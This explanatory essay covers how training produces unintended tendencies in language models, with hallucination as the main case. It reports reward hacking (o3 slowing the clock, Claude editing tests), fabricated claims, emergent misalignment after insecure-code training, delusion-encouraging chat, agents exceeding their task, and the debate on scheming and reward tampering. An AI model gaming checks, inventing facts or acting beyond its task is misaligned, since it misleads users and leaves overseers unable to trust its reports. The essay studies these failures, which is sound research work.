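# Why training gives AI models tendencies their designers did not want, with hallucination as the main example

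## What is a model trained to do, and what would it mean for it to have a drive?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers choose something they can measure, such as how well the model predicts a page of text or how high a grade its answer earns, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model to improve that measurement. No programmer writes the rules by which the model answers a question. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls AI "grown more than designed" in *An Alien Mind*.

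Training gives models some unwanted tendencies. They invent court cases and birthdays and present them in the same assured tone as real ones. They also flatter users, and they sometimes earn a grade without doing the work it was meant to measure. Researchers call the invention of facts hallucination, and it is the best documented of these tendencies. To explain any of them, we first need to know what number training pushes up or down.

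### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, a very long list of numbers that *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares to the dials on a big machine. *A Full Description of an LLM*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of AI, describes Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Given any text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the model picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers on different runs.

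The parameters start out random and the output is gibberish. Training consists of feeding the model real text and comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually came next. The score for this comparison is the prediction loss. For one token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token; for a whole text of N tokens, it is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

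Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it, given all the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum. A token at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the loss rises sharply when the model treats the actual token as very unlikely. The training program reduces the loss by gradient descent. It works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves each one slightly that way. The tutorial *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy* implements the loss and the update in a few lines of code.

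Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and, for simplicity, the model has only three candidates for the last token: Canberra at 0.5, Sydney at 0.3 and Melbourne at 0.2. The loss on this token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores, one per token. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the token's probability, minus 1 for the token that came next in the text, so the slopes are −0.5 for Canberra, +0.3 for Sydney and +0.2 for Melbourne. Training moves each score against its slope, so a step of size 1 raises Canberra's score by 0.5 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.2. The new probabilities are 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.38. In a real model the step is far smaller, and it changes the parameters that produce the scores, so it also shifts the model's predictions about other texts.

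This calculation uses no information about Australia itself. If the text had come from a web page whose author wrote "Sydney", the same step would have raised Sydney's score by 0.7 and lowered Canberra's by 0.5. The loss measures how well the model predicts text, so the truth affects it only through what the text says. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this objective leads to errors even when the training data contain none.

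### From base model to assistant

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats that step over an enormous body of text. Llama 3.1 was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Developers measure the prediction loss, but they hope the model will gain general knowledge and ability, on the theory that a program cannot predict chemistry textbooks and court rulings very well without picking up some chemistry and law. The product is a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may well write five more, as on a quiz page. Sanderson and Sun point out that completing a random passage from the internet is very different from being a good assistant. Developers try to close that gap in post-training, which is everything after pretraining.

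Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example dialogues in which an assistant responds well, and the model learns to imitate the assistant by predicting its side of the dialogue. The prediction loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the text is different. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this step as drawing out and formatting abilities more than adding them. The loss measures how probable the model makes the exact words of the example responses, but developers hope the model will also answer new questions as the person who wrote those responses would have.

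The model is then trained on judgements of quality. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a judge gives each one a score called the reward, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model has no correct text to copy, and the aim is to maximise the average reward over the answers it produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people's preferences between answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says the judge may be a human or a small model trained to predict human taste. The judge may also be an AI that checks the answer against a written set of principles, which companies call a "spec" or a "constitution". Pachocki says that the checking is usually done this way. Developers want the verdict that a well-informed judge would reach after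 checking everything, but the reward records the actual judge's verdict at that moment, and the two can differ.

For some tasks, a program can assign the reward automatically by checking whether a proof is valid or a piece of code passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only such checks for reinforcement learning, because a separate reward model would have introduced its own noise. Developers hope that the skill will carry over to work that no program can check. *What Broke & Why* points out, however, that reinforcement learning cannot reward an attempt the model never makes, and Pachocki concedes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify.

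Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every stage of their work at the Allen Institute for AI. Training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with roughly 47 days spent on the base model and nine on imitation, preferences and graded tasks. The stages also overlap. The Olmo team mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the base model's training to prepare it for the later stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes overlapping stages and developers who alternate between training and testing. A base model in 2026 therefore reflects more than just the text of the internet.

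### Whose target?

When people say that a model "missed its target", "target" can mean at least three things: the training objective, which is the number the training procedure computes; what the designers intended when they chose that objective; or what the user needs.

The prediction loss can favor text that is worse for the user. Lawyers cite cases in their briefs and hardly ever admit that they don't know the case law. So, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a paragraph with made-up precedents is closer to a real brief than the sentence "I don't know the precedent" would be, although the user would be much better off with the admission. Calling both an invented citation and a garbled sentence "errors" hides the fact that the citation does well on the prediction loss and badly by every other standard, while the garbled sentence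 does badly by all of them.

Designers and users can also want different things. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 towards short answers, reasoning that typical users dislike wordiness. A student who wants every step of a derivation may therefore get a short reply from a model that is working as its designers planned. Even when designers write their intentions down in a constitution, the training procedure uses the scores that an AI grader outputs after comparing answers with the document, not the document itself. Pachocki reports that this works very well on average but can be brittle, since it depends on how many situations the grading covered and how the model generalises from them.

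A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. When designers and users want the same thing, we can call it the intended behaviour, which the training objective only approximates. Both are distinct from the finished model's tendencies, which are a property of the model itself.

### What a drive is

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He argued that advanced goal-seeking systems of any design will have such drives, because almost any goal gives a system reason to protect itself and gather resources.

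With language models, people usually notice a repeated behaviour first and then look for its cause, so a workable definition of a drive has to be based on behaviour. A drive is a stable learned tendency to produce some kind of outcome or output, and the evidence for it is what the model does across varied situations. The word does not imply feeling or a conscious aim.

Behavior has to be observed in varied situations, because a single instance can mislead. In the chess example from the essay *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a program that wins however its opponent moves reliably steers the board into checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. A single win would not show that. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, suggests that the Sphex wasp may be a fairly flexible animal with a glitch in one specific circumstance. The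 wasp is famous for that glitch, inspecting its nest again each time an experimenter moves its prey, which makes it look as if it follows a mindless recipe. If a model invents a citation in response to one prompt, that could be a quirk of the prompt or a general tendency. To find out, a tester has to change the wording, the topic and the stakes.

Tendencies also differ in how adaptable they are. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the same supplement, reserves the word "wants" for systems that steer towards outcomes, anticipate obstacles and adapt to changing circumstances. A model could have a stable tendency to fill gaps with plausible dates without doing any of these things, which is one reason people disagree over whether hallucination should be called a drive.

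Even a very stable tendency doesn't show whether a system has a goal. A simple thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees with a metal strip that bends with the heat, while a chess program searches through possible moves for positions that score highly. Both return to the same end after a disturbance, but only the chess program contains anything much like a representation of that end. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AIs to want things, but they don't claim that a motive causes hallucination. In a footnote to their discussion of the legal brief, they allow that the model may have a literal motivation to imitate people, or sixteen motivations that happen to add up to imitation in this setting, or internal machinery that "motivation" describes badly. They regard it as fairly clear only that training on text prediction left the AI with an "unintended behavioral disposition".

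These possibilities predict different behavior. If a developer forbids case citations, a model with something like a goal of sounding like a lawyer should find other ways to sound like one, perhaps by inventing statutes, whereas a model with a narrow habit of completing text that looks like a citation should just stop. Behavior in new situations is therefore evidence about what is inside the model, although two mechanisms can produce the same behavior in every situation anyone has tried. Reading the raw parameters does not help. Llama's entry for the word "right" is a list of 16,384 numbers that begins with −0.00089 and 0.0109.

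### Hallucination, and three wrong birthdays

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues remark that it has little in common with human hallucination, in which a person sees things that aren't there.

A hallucination that contradicts the prompt is called intrinsic. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The right answer, 1, could be found by counting the letters in the question. A hallucination that contradicts the training data or outside reality is called extrinsic. An example is a model praising the unique collections of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

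The bookshop example comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), whose definition of hallucination would leave out the phrase "or with outside reality". *HalluLens* defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to, in its training data or in the prompt, and treats factual accuracy as a separate matter. In one of its examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with everything the model learned. In another example, a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where the Games took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be a hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the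 document.

The plain definition covers the Mars case, since "Paris" is a false statement about the document. It does count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, and there Bang and colleagues have a practical point, because newer information would fix that answer, whereas the remedy for the imaginary bookshop is abstention, meaning that the model says "I don't know" or otherwise declines to assert anything. The definition also changes the count, so readers need to know which one was used to interpret a hallucination rate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses one test that marks a true statement as hallucinated if the supplied text does not support it.

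In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to give the day and month only "if you know". On three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

Three runs of one model are too few to estimate an error rate, and the model is now old. Still, a model that had learned one wrong date from a web page would tend to repeat it, whereas three different dates look more like draws from a wide spread of possibilities, even though the prompt told the model to answer only "if you know". Other models also gave inconsistent answers when the same researchers asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT, another DeepSeek model and a Llama model gave three different titles and placed the work at three universities, in 2002, 2005 and 2007. None gave the right title or the right year, 2001.

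The probabilities behind such answers need not be badly wrong. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a 70 percent chance should be correct. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. If a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it outputs has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. The user sees only the date, and "15-06" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 99 percent or a third of one percent.

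## How can training on one thing produce a tendency towards another?

Training a model on one thing can teach it another in at least four ways. The score may have a loophole that the model learns to exploit. The score may be sound, but the model may learn a rule that agrees with it only on the training examples. Training may also strengthen habits that happened to accompany good scores, along with the skills that earned them. Or the examples may change what kind of character the model is playing, which also changes behaviour that none of the examples covered. These explanations overlap, and several can apply to a single behaviour.

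### Loopholes in the score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a ministry ranks schools by exam results, teachers drill pupils for the exam, and the results become a worse measure of what pupils know. Training can make a model's grade less reliable in the same way, without anyone intending it, because training adjusts the model towards whatever raises the grade.

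A little arithmetic shows why pushing harder makes this worse. Suppose an answer's score S is its true quality Q plus the judge's error E, that the two are independent, and that both follow a bell curve around zero. Among answers with score s, the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s]=\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}\,s$$

where the σ² terms are the variances of quality and error. If those are equal, half of any high score is error: an answer that scores 2 points above average is really 1 point better, and one that scores 6 above is 3 points better. Selecting for higher scores still buys quality here, but the score overstates it by more and more. The bell curve is also a generous assumption. If a few answers earn enormous scores by fooling the judge completely, the top of the ranking will consist mostly of those, and they may be no better than average.

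Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI risk, gives an example involving o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When a user asked o3 to make a program run faster, it instead slowed the computer's clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. Its written reasoning indicated that this was cheating. Todd notes that o3 had gone through much more reinforcement learning on coding problems than earlier models, and that this appears to have made it cheat more as a side effect. Anthropic reported similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes made code pass its tests by returning the expected values directly or by editing the tests. Training can produce flattery in the same way when the people who rate a model's answers like being flattered.

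Developers improve the score by patching loopholes as they find them. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are rarely perfect, because people mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a developer who wants reliable software might reward a model for writing many tests, since tests usually help, but the model can then earn the reward by writing hundreds of pointless ones.

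### A sound score and the wrong lesson

Even if the score measured exactly what the programmers wanted, the trained model might pursue a different objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, drew the distinction that most later work uses. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intended, and inner alignment means matching the trained model's own objective to the training objective. The slowed clock is a failure of outer alignment, because the trick did exactly what the measurement rewarded.

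In their example of an inner failure, a program learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red. It gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A rule that gave 1 point for reaching anything red would assign the same score to every run through every training maze, so nothing in the scores favours one rule over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the two rules would reward different actions. The trained program may go to a door there, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object.

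Hubinger and colleagues limit the inner problem to models that search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. A chess program does this, unlike a thermostat. It is hard to establish whether a given language model does. But researchers can ask what objective a system's behaviour appears to serve, and test their answer by changing the situation.

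Langosco, Koch and colleagues studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent, a neural network that sees the screen and picks the moves, starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

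The researchers then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. They had learned something like "go right", which had earned the full reward on every training level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which agents keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent running right will bump into many coins by accident, so how often the agents missed the coin is less useful than it sounds. A later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), found that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

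In the original experiment, the agents might have been heading for the wall beside which the coin had always stood, rather than simply going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times, and every time they went through and carried on to the right. Yet the critic, the part of the same network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. The critic and the part of the network that chooses actions had thus learned different stand-ins for the coin.

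When just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both remedies required the researchers to know that the coin's position mattered. In another of Langosco's games, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The reward did not distinguish between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape, and a developer might not notice the ambiguity.

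Langosco and colleagues also offer a way to separate goal misgeneralisation from the other things that can go wrong. A model that exploits a faulty score still scores well. A model that has learned the wrong goal scores badly once conditions change, even if the score is perfect. To separate that from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the new environment:

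$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left side is the probability of that path if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is its probability if the system is a device following fixed responses, averaged over possible devices. If the score is low but the goal explanation fits better, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation. On a small grid where both sides could be calculated, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation is intractable for a large model, so in practice people judge by eye.

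### Habits that ride along with the reward

Reinforcement learning has a further peculiarity, which is visible in its arithmetic. In the simplest version, after the model has written an answer of T tokens, the change to the parameters θ is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here R is the reward for the whole answer, b is a baseline such as the average reward for that question, and η sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely. The factor (R − b) is the same for every token, so if the answer scores above the baseline, training makes the cheerful opening, the needless table and the wrong turn halfway through more likely, along with the decisive step of the reasoning.

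Much of this cancels out over many answers. If a cheerful opening appears equally often in good and bad answers, the pushes up and down average out. But if cheerful openings are more common in high-scoring answers for some unrelated reason, for instance because the model tends to open cheerfully on topics it knows well, training strengthens the habit even though the openings don't improve the scores.

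Alex Turner builds a general argument on this kind of reasoning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward is a signal that changes a system's parameters, and that people misread the word when they picture a system that comes to want reward as a gambler wants money. In his example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever leads to rubbish ending up in bins, but it need not produce any interest in the button. He asks why, if the bin stood in a blue room, anyone would expect the robot to learn to seek reward any more than to seek blue walls.

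The formula above makes certain outputs more likely in certain situations, through whatever parameter change does so most directly. That change need not involve the computation that first produced the output. This is enough to explain how a side habit can develop. People often summarise the essay as making a stronger claim, that reward reinforces whatever computation came before it, but Turner withdrew that wording in November 2022 because it is not true in general.

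In one of Langosco's games, an agent collects keys, which open chests, and gets points only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The researchers then gave the agent twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless to it. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it already had. Collecting keys had preceded every reward in training, and the agent kept doing it even when the keys were no use.

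In a follow-up, Turner argues that the frequency of cheating by newer models does not refute him, because finding an unintended way to complete a task, such as slowing the clock, is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence about the latter, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He concedes that a model that does not tamper with its reward function could still choose its actions because they maximise reward, and that nobody knows how to test for this reliably.

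He has also given up one of his original arguments. In 2022 he reasoned that a system early in reinforcement learning could not yet be thinking about reward, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. But a language model has already read a great deal about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, by the time it reaches that stage. Others reject more of his argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the essayist gwern considers reward the real target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs either way.

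### Choosing a character

Pretraining on text introduces a mechanism that the game-playing agents lack, since they start from random parameters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate a vast range of characters, because predicting a novel or a forum argument requires some account of who is talking. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. The three work at Anthropic and say that the idea is not original to them.

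On this view, a training example is a piece of evidence about who the Assistant is. In the strictest version, training works like Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{example}) \propto P(\text{example}\mid\text{character})\,P(\text{character})$$

As an invented example, suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer rather than a saboteur. A conscientious programmer puts an unrequested security hole in code in one of every thousand tasks, and a saboteur does so in one of every two. A single example of such code shifts the odds to about 5 to 1 in favour of the saboteur. The Assistant then becomes more likely to do the other things saboteurs do. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong, but it shows how a narrow lesson could have broad effects.

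Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests and found that the models afterwards expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. When the researchers kept the code the same but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad change in behaviour disappeared. If the model had simply absorbed a habit from the code, the wording of the request should have mattered much less. The request changes what the code suggests about its writer's character, since a programmer who writes insecure code when asked for it is just being obliging.

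The persona model also explains some otherwise puzzling false claims. For example, o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It had no laptop, but a human programmer writing the same reply might well have had one.

The theory is less convincing at explaining behaviour that no human character would show. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the limitations of the underlying model, which fails to portray a coherent Assistant, much as an author can make chemistry mistakes when writing a chemist. That may be right, but a theory that attributes human-like behaviour to the character and everything else to the underlying model is hard to disprove. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide between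 a task the model usually prefers and a harmful one. It wrote the outcome leading to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and the other outcome 1 percent of the time, even though it was completing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything outside the character produces goal-directed behaviour.

If models draw on the characters in their training text, changing that text should change how they behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One got ordinary web data, and a second got the same data with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got the unfiltered data plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, about AIs in high-stakes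 situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI that designed it. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions, so the "textbook" questions test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

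| Model's reading | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is large, but the fall from 40 to 6 is more persuasive because no documents had been written to match those questions. Random guessing between two options would pick the misaligned action half the time, however, so the 45 percent baseline may reflect a small model choosing nearly at random more than the influence of stories about evil robots. The documents about misaligned AI barely changed that rate and had no effect on answers to the textbook questions. The experiment also measured only which option a model picks in a written question, and an agent in the middle of a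 long task may behave differently.

The effect persisted after all four models went through the same post-training on example conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model then made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on the good examples. Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

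Before this experiment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had argued that pretraining text has only a minor influence on a model's values. The group pointed out that Claude does not behave like the Terminator, and that its unintended traits, such as flattery, seem to come more from what post-training rewarded. A difference of 25 points after identical post-training is some evidence against that view. But the experiment's post-training did not include the long reinforcement learning on hard problems that the group expects to matter most, and its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse by people, not with deceptive or power-seeking AIs. It is still unclear how much influence pretraining keeps in the largest models.

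### What contraception proves

Long before these experiments, people argued about learned goals by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who care about food, love and sex, which used to lead to descendants, and few who care about the frequency of their genes. When people invented contraception, they used it even though it meant having fewer descendants. Hubinger and colleagues use the choice not to have children to illustrate an inner failure, but add in a footnote that they "do not expect our analogy to live up to intense scrutiny".

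In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare today's mostly helpful models with prehistoric humans, who did a pretty good job of passing on their genes. They argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and one with strange drives that usually coincide with helping would both act helpful in ordinary conditions. But a more capable AI has new options, as humans did once they had technology, and some of those options let it follow its drives without helping. Telling the two AIs apart therefore requires looking at extreme situations, where Yudkowsky and Soares find much to worry about. For instance, ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions over long conversations, although it will readily explain that doing so is harmful.

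The analogy is a sound counterexample to the claim that selecting for X must produce a mind that pursues X, since anyone who makes that claim has to explain contraception. Turner uses it this way. It is weaker as a forecast of what AI training will produce, because it is a single case and evolution differs from AI training in ways that could matter a great deal.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for training than evolution is, because developers can shape training deliberately, whereas evolution had no plan. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks careful breeding might break down only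 far beyond current human abilities. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that a breeder chooses the animals' surroundings as well as which ones breed, just as developers choose a model's training data.

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) makes a related point about ice cream, another common example of a taste that evolution did not select for. Ancestral humans had no ice cream, so evolution could not select against a liking for it. Developers, he argues, can penalise behaviour they dislike when it appears in training.

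Defenders of the evolution analogy answer that breeders get the traits they select for, but also others they were not looking at. Pugs bred for flat faces, for example, struggle to breathe. Breeders also started with an animal whose basic nature they knew, and nobody knows a language model that well. Pope's argument has a similar limit, because developers can penalise a taste for ice cream only if some training situation contains ice cream. Christiano himself accepts part of this, agreeing that training an AI to maximise reward does not generally make it motivated by reward. He also agrees that at some level of ability a very wide range of motives would produce good behaviour in training, since behaving well would help an AI keep its influence.

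That last point resembles a counting argument, which says that many possible goals would make an AI behave well in training, but few of them are goals we want. Without some reason to expect one of those few, we should expect one of the others. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticise a version of this argument about scheming, which means that an AI feigns good behaviour while pursuing ulterior goals. They object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't learn anything useful. Far more possible networks memorise the training examples and fail on new ones than learn the underlying pattern, yet trained networks routinely learn the pattern, because training doesn't pick networks at random.

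CoinRun suggests that a network can learn the wrong rule because it is simpler than the right one. Rather than memorising their levels, the agents learned a general rule that worked on levels they had never seen, but the rule was "go right" instead of "find the coin". Networks seem to favour simple rules, which is why they generalise at all, and "go right" is the simpler of the two. The number of possible goals is therefore a poor guide to which one a network will learn. That depends on which rule is easiest to learn from the examples provided, and on whether the developers included the few examples that would have ruled it out. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels was enough, but only because someone already knew to move it. Another answer, which seems weaker, is that engineers worked for years on techniques to prevent memorisation and nobody has yet done the equivalent for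 scheming.

### Two kinds of alignment training

Developers of the largest models face the same difficulty. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI in September 2026, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. As models become more capable, people give them more abstract work in settings less like their training, including ones with many other AIs, which makes it hard to be sure how they will act. He describes two kinds of alignment training in current use.

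One is the grading against written principles, which he considers effective on average but brittle. His example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had been taught elsewhere. Like the runners in CoinRun, they had learned something narrower than their trainers intended.

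The other kind of approach relies on what the model learned from its training text. Developers write documents that show good behaviour, or steer the model towards the better characters it has already learned, in line with the persona model. Pachocki writes that if a model that reasons in a generally decent way is later trained hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its reasoning so that it still sounds decent but permits whatever achieves the goal. He suspects that this happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model. OpenAI is working on both approaches and on mixtures of them, but it has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

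## Why does learning to predict text produce invented facts?

Text that cites an invented precedent can look more like a real legal brief than text that admits ignorance. Yudkowsky and Soares show this in *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* with made-up cases such as "Carson v. Haddonfield, 115 F.3d 64 (8th Cir. 2005)", which has two parties, a volume number, a page, a court and a year, all in the right order.

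Pretraining scores a model only on the probabilities it gives to text that people wrote, never on the citations it invents. Suppose the model is predicting a real brief and has reached the volume number of a citation. It has no record of the case, and 1,000 volume numbers look equally likely. If it spreads its probability evenly over them, the loss on this token is ln 1,000, or 6.9, whichever number the lawyer wrote. If it gives 90 percent of its probability to an admission of ignorance and spreads the remaining 10 percent over the numbers, the loss is ln 10,000, or 9.2. Because training lowers the loss, it pushes the model to spread its probability over possible citations. This is a sensible way to predict a brief, but it produces an invented case when a user asks for a brief and the software draws one of those numbers at random.

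Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the same point in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, using a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always get the facts wrong.

Telling the model to admit ignorance may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the model then does something like playing a lawyer who would say "I don't know the precedent" if necessary, but who never needs to because the lawyer in the role knows the precedents. This is a conjecture about what happens inside the model, but it would explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays in response to a prompt that asked for an answer only "if you know".

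### Whose ignorance the text records

Training text does contain some admissions of ignorance. Suppose that out of every 1,000 documents that raise the question of somebody's birthday, 999 give the date and in one the author admits to not knowing it. Let q be the probability with which the model abstains. The average loss on the choice between giving a date and abstaining is

$$L(q) = -0.999\,\ln(1-q) - 0.001\,\ln q$$

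This curve is lowest at q = 0.001, so the model that minimises loss abstains once in 1,000 times, as often as the authors did. Its loss on this choice is about 0.008.

Suppose the model has no information about the birthday in 400 of the 1,000 cases. A user would want it to abstain in those 400. But if the model can't tell which documents contain the rare admission, raising q from 0.001 to 0.4 increases the loss about 65-fold, to 0.51. The figure of one in 1,000 reflects how often obituary writers didn't know the date, regardless of how much the model knows, and those writers have usually asked the family.

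A model can use the context to predict when to abstain, which improves on abstaining at a flat rate. For example, historians often write that nobody knows when a medieval saint was born, so a model can learn to abstain on such questions. But it has then learned the limits of the historians' knowledge rather than its own. Wherever the author knew something that the model doesn't, the prediction loss still favours a guess.

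### Judging statements and producing them

These examples suggest that good prediction leads to invented facts, but they don't prove it. A proof has to account for models that never make an error, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything, or one that recites a random document from its training data, as long as the documents are true. Both predict text very badly. The reciting model gives a probability of zero to every document it hasn't seen, so its loss on new text is infinite. Kalai and colleagues therefore set out to show that a model that predicts well must make certain kinds of errors.

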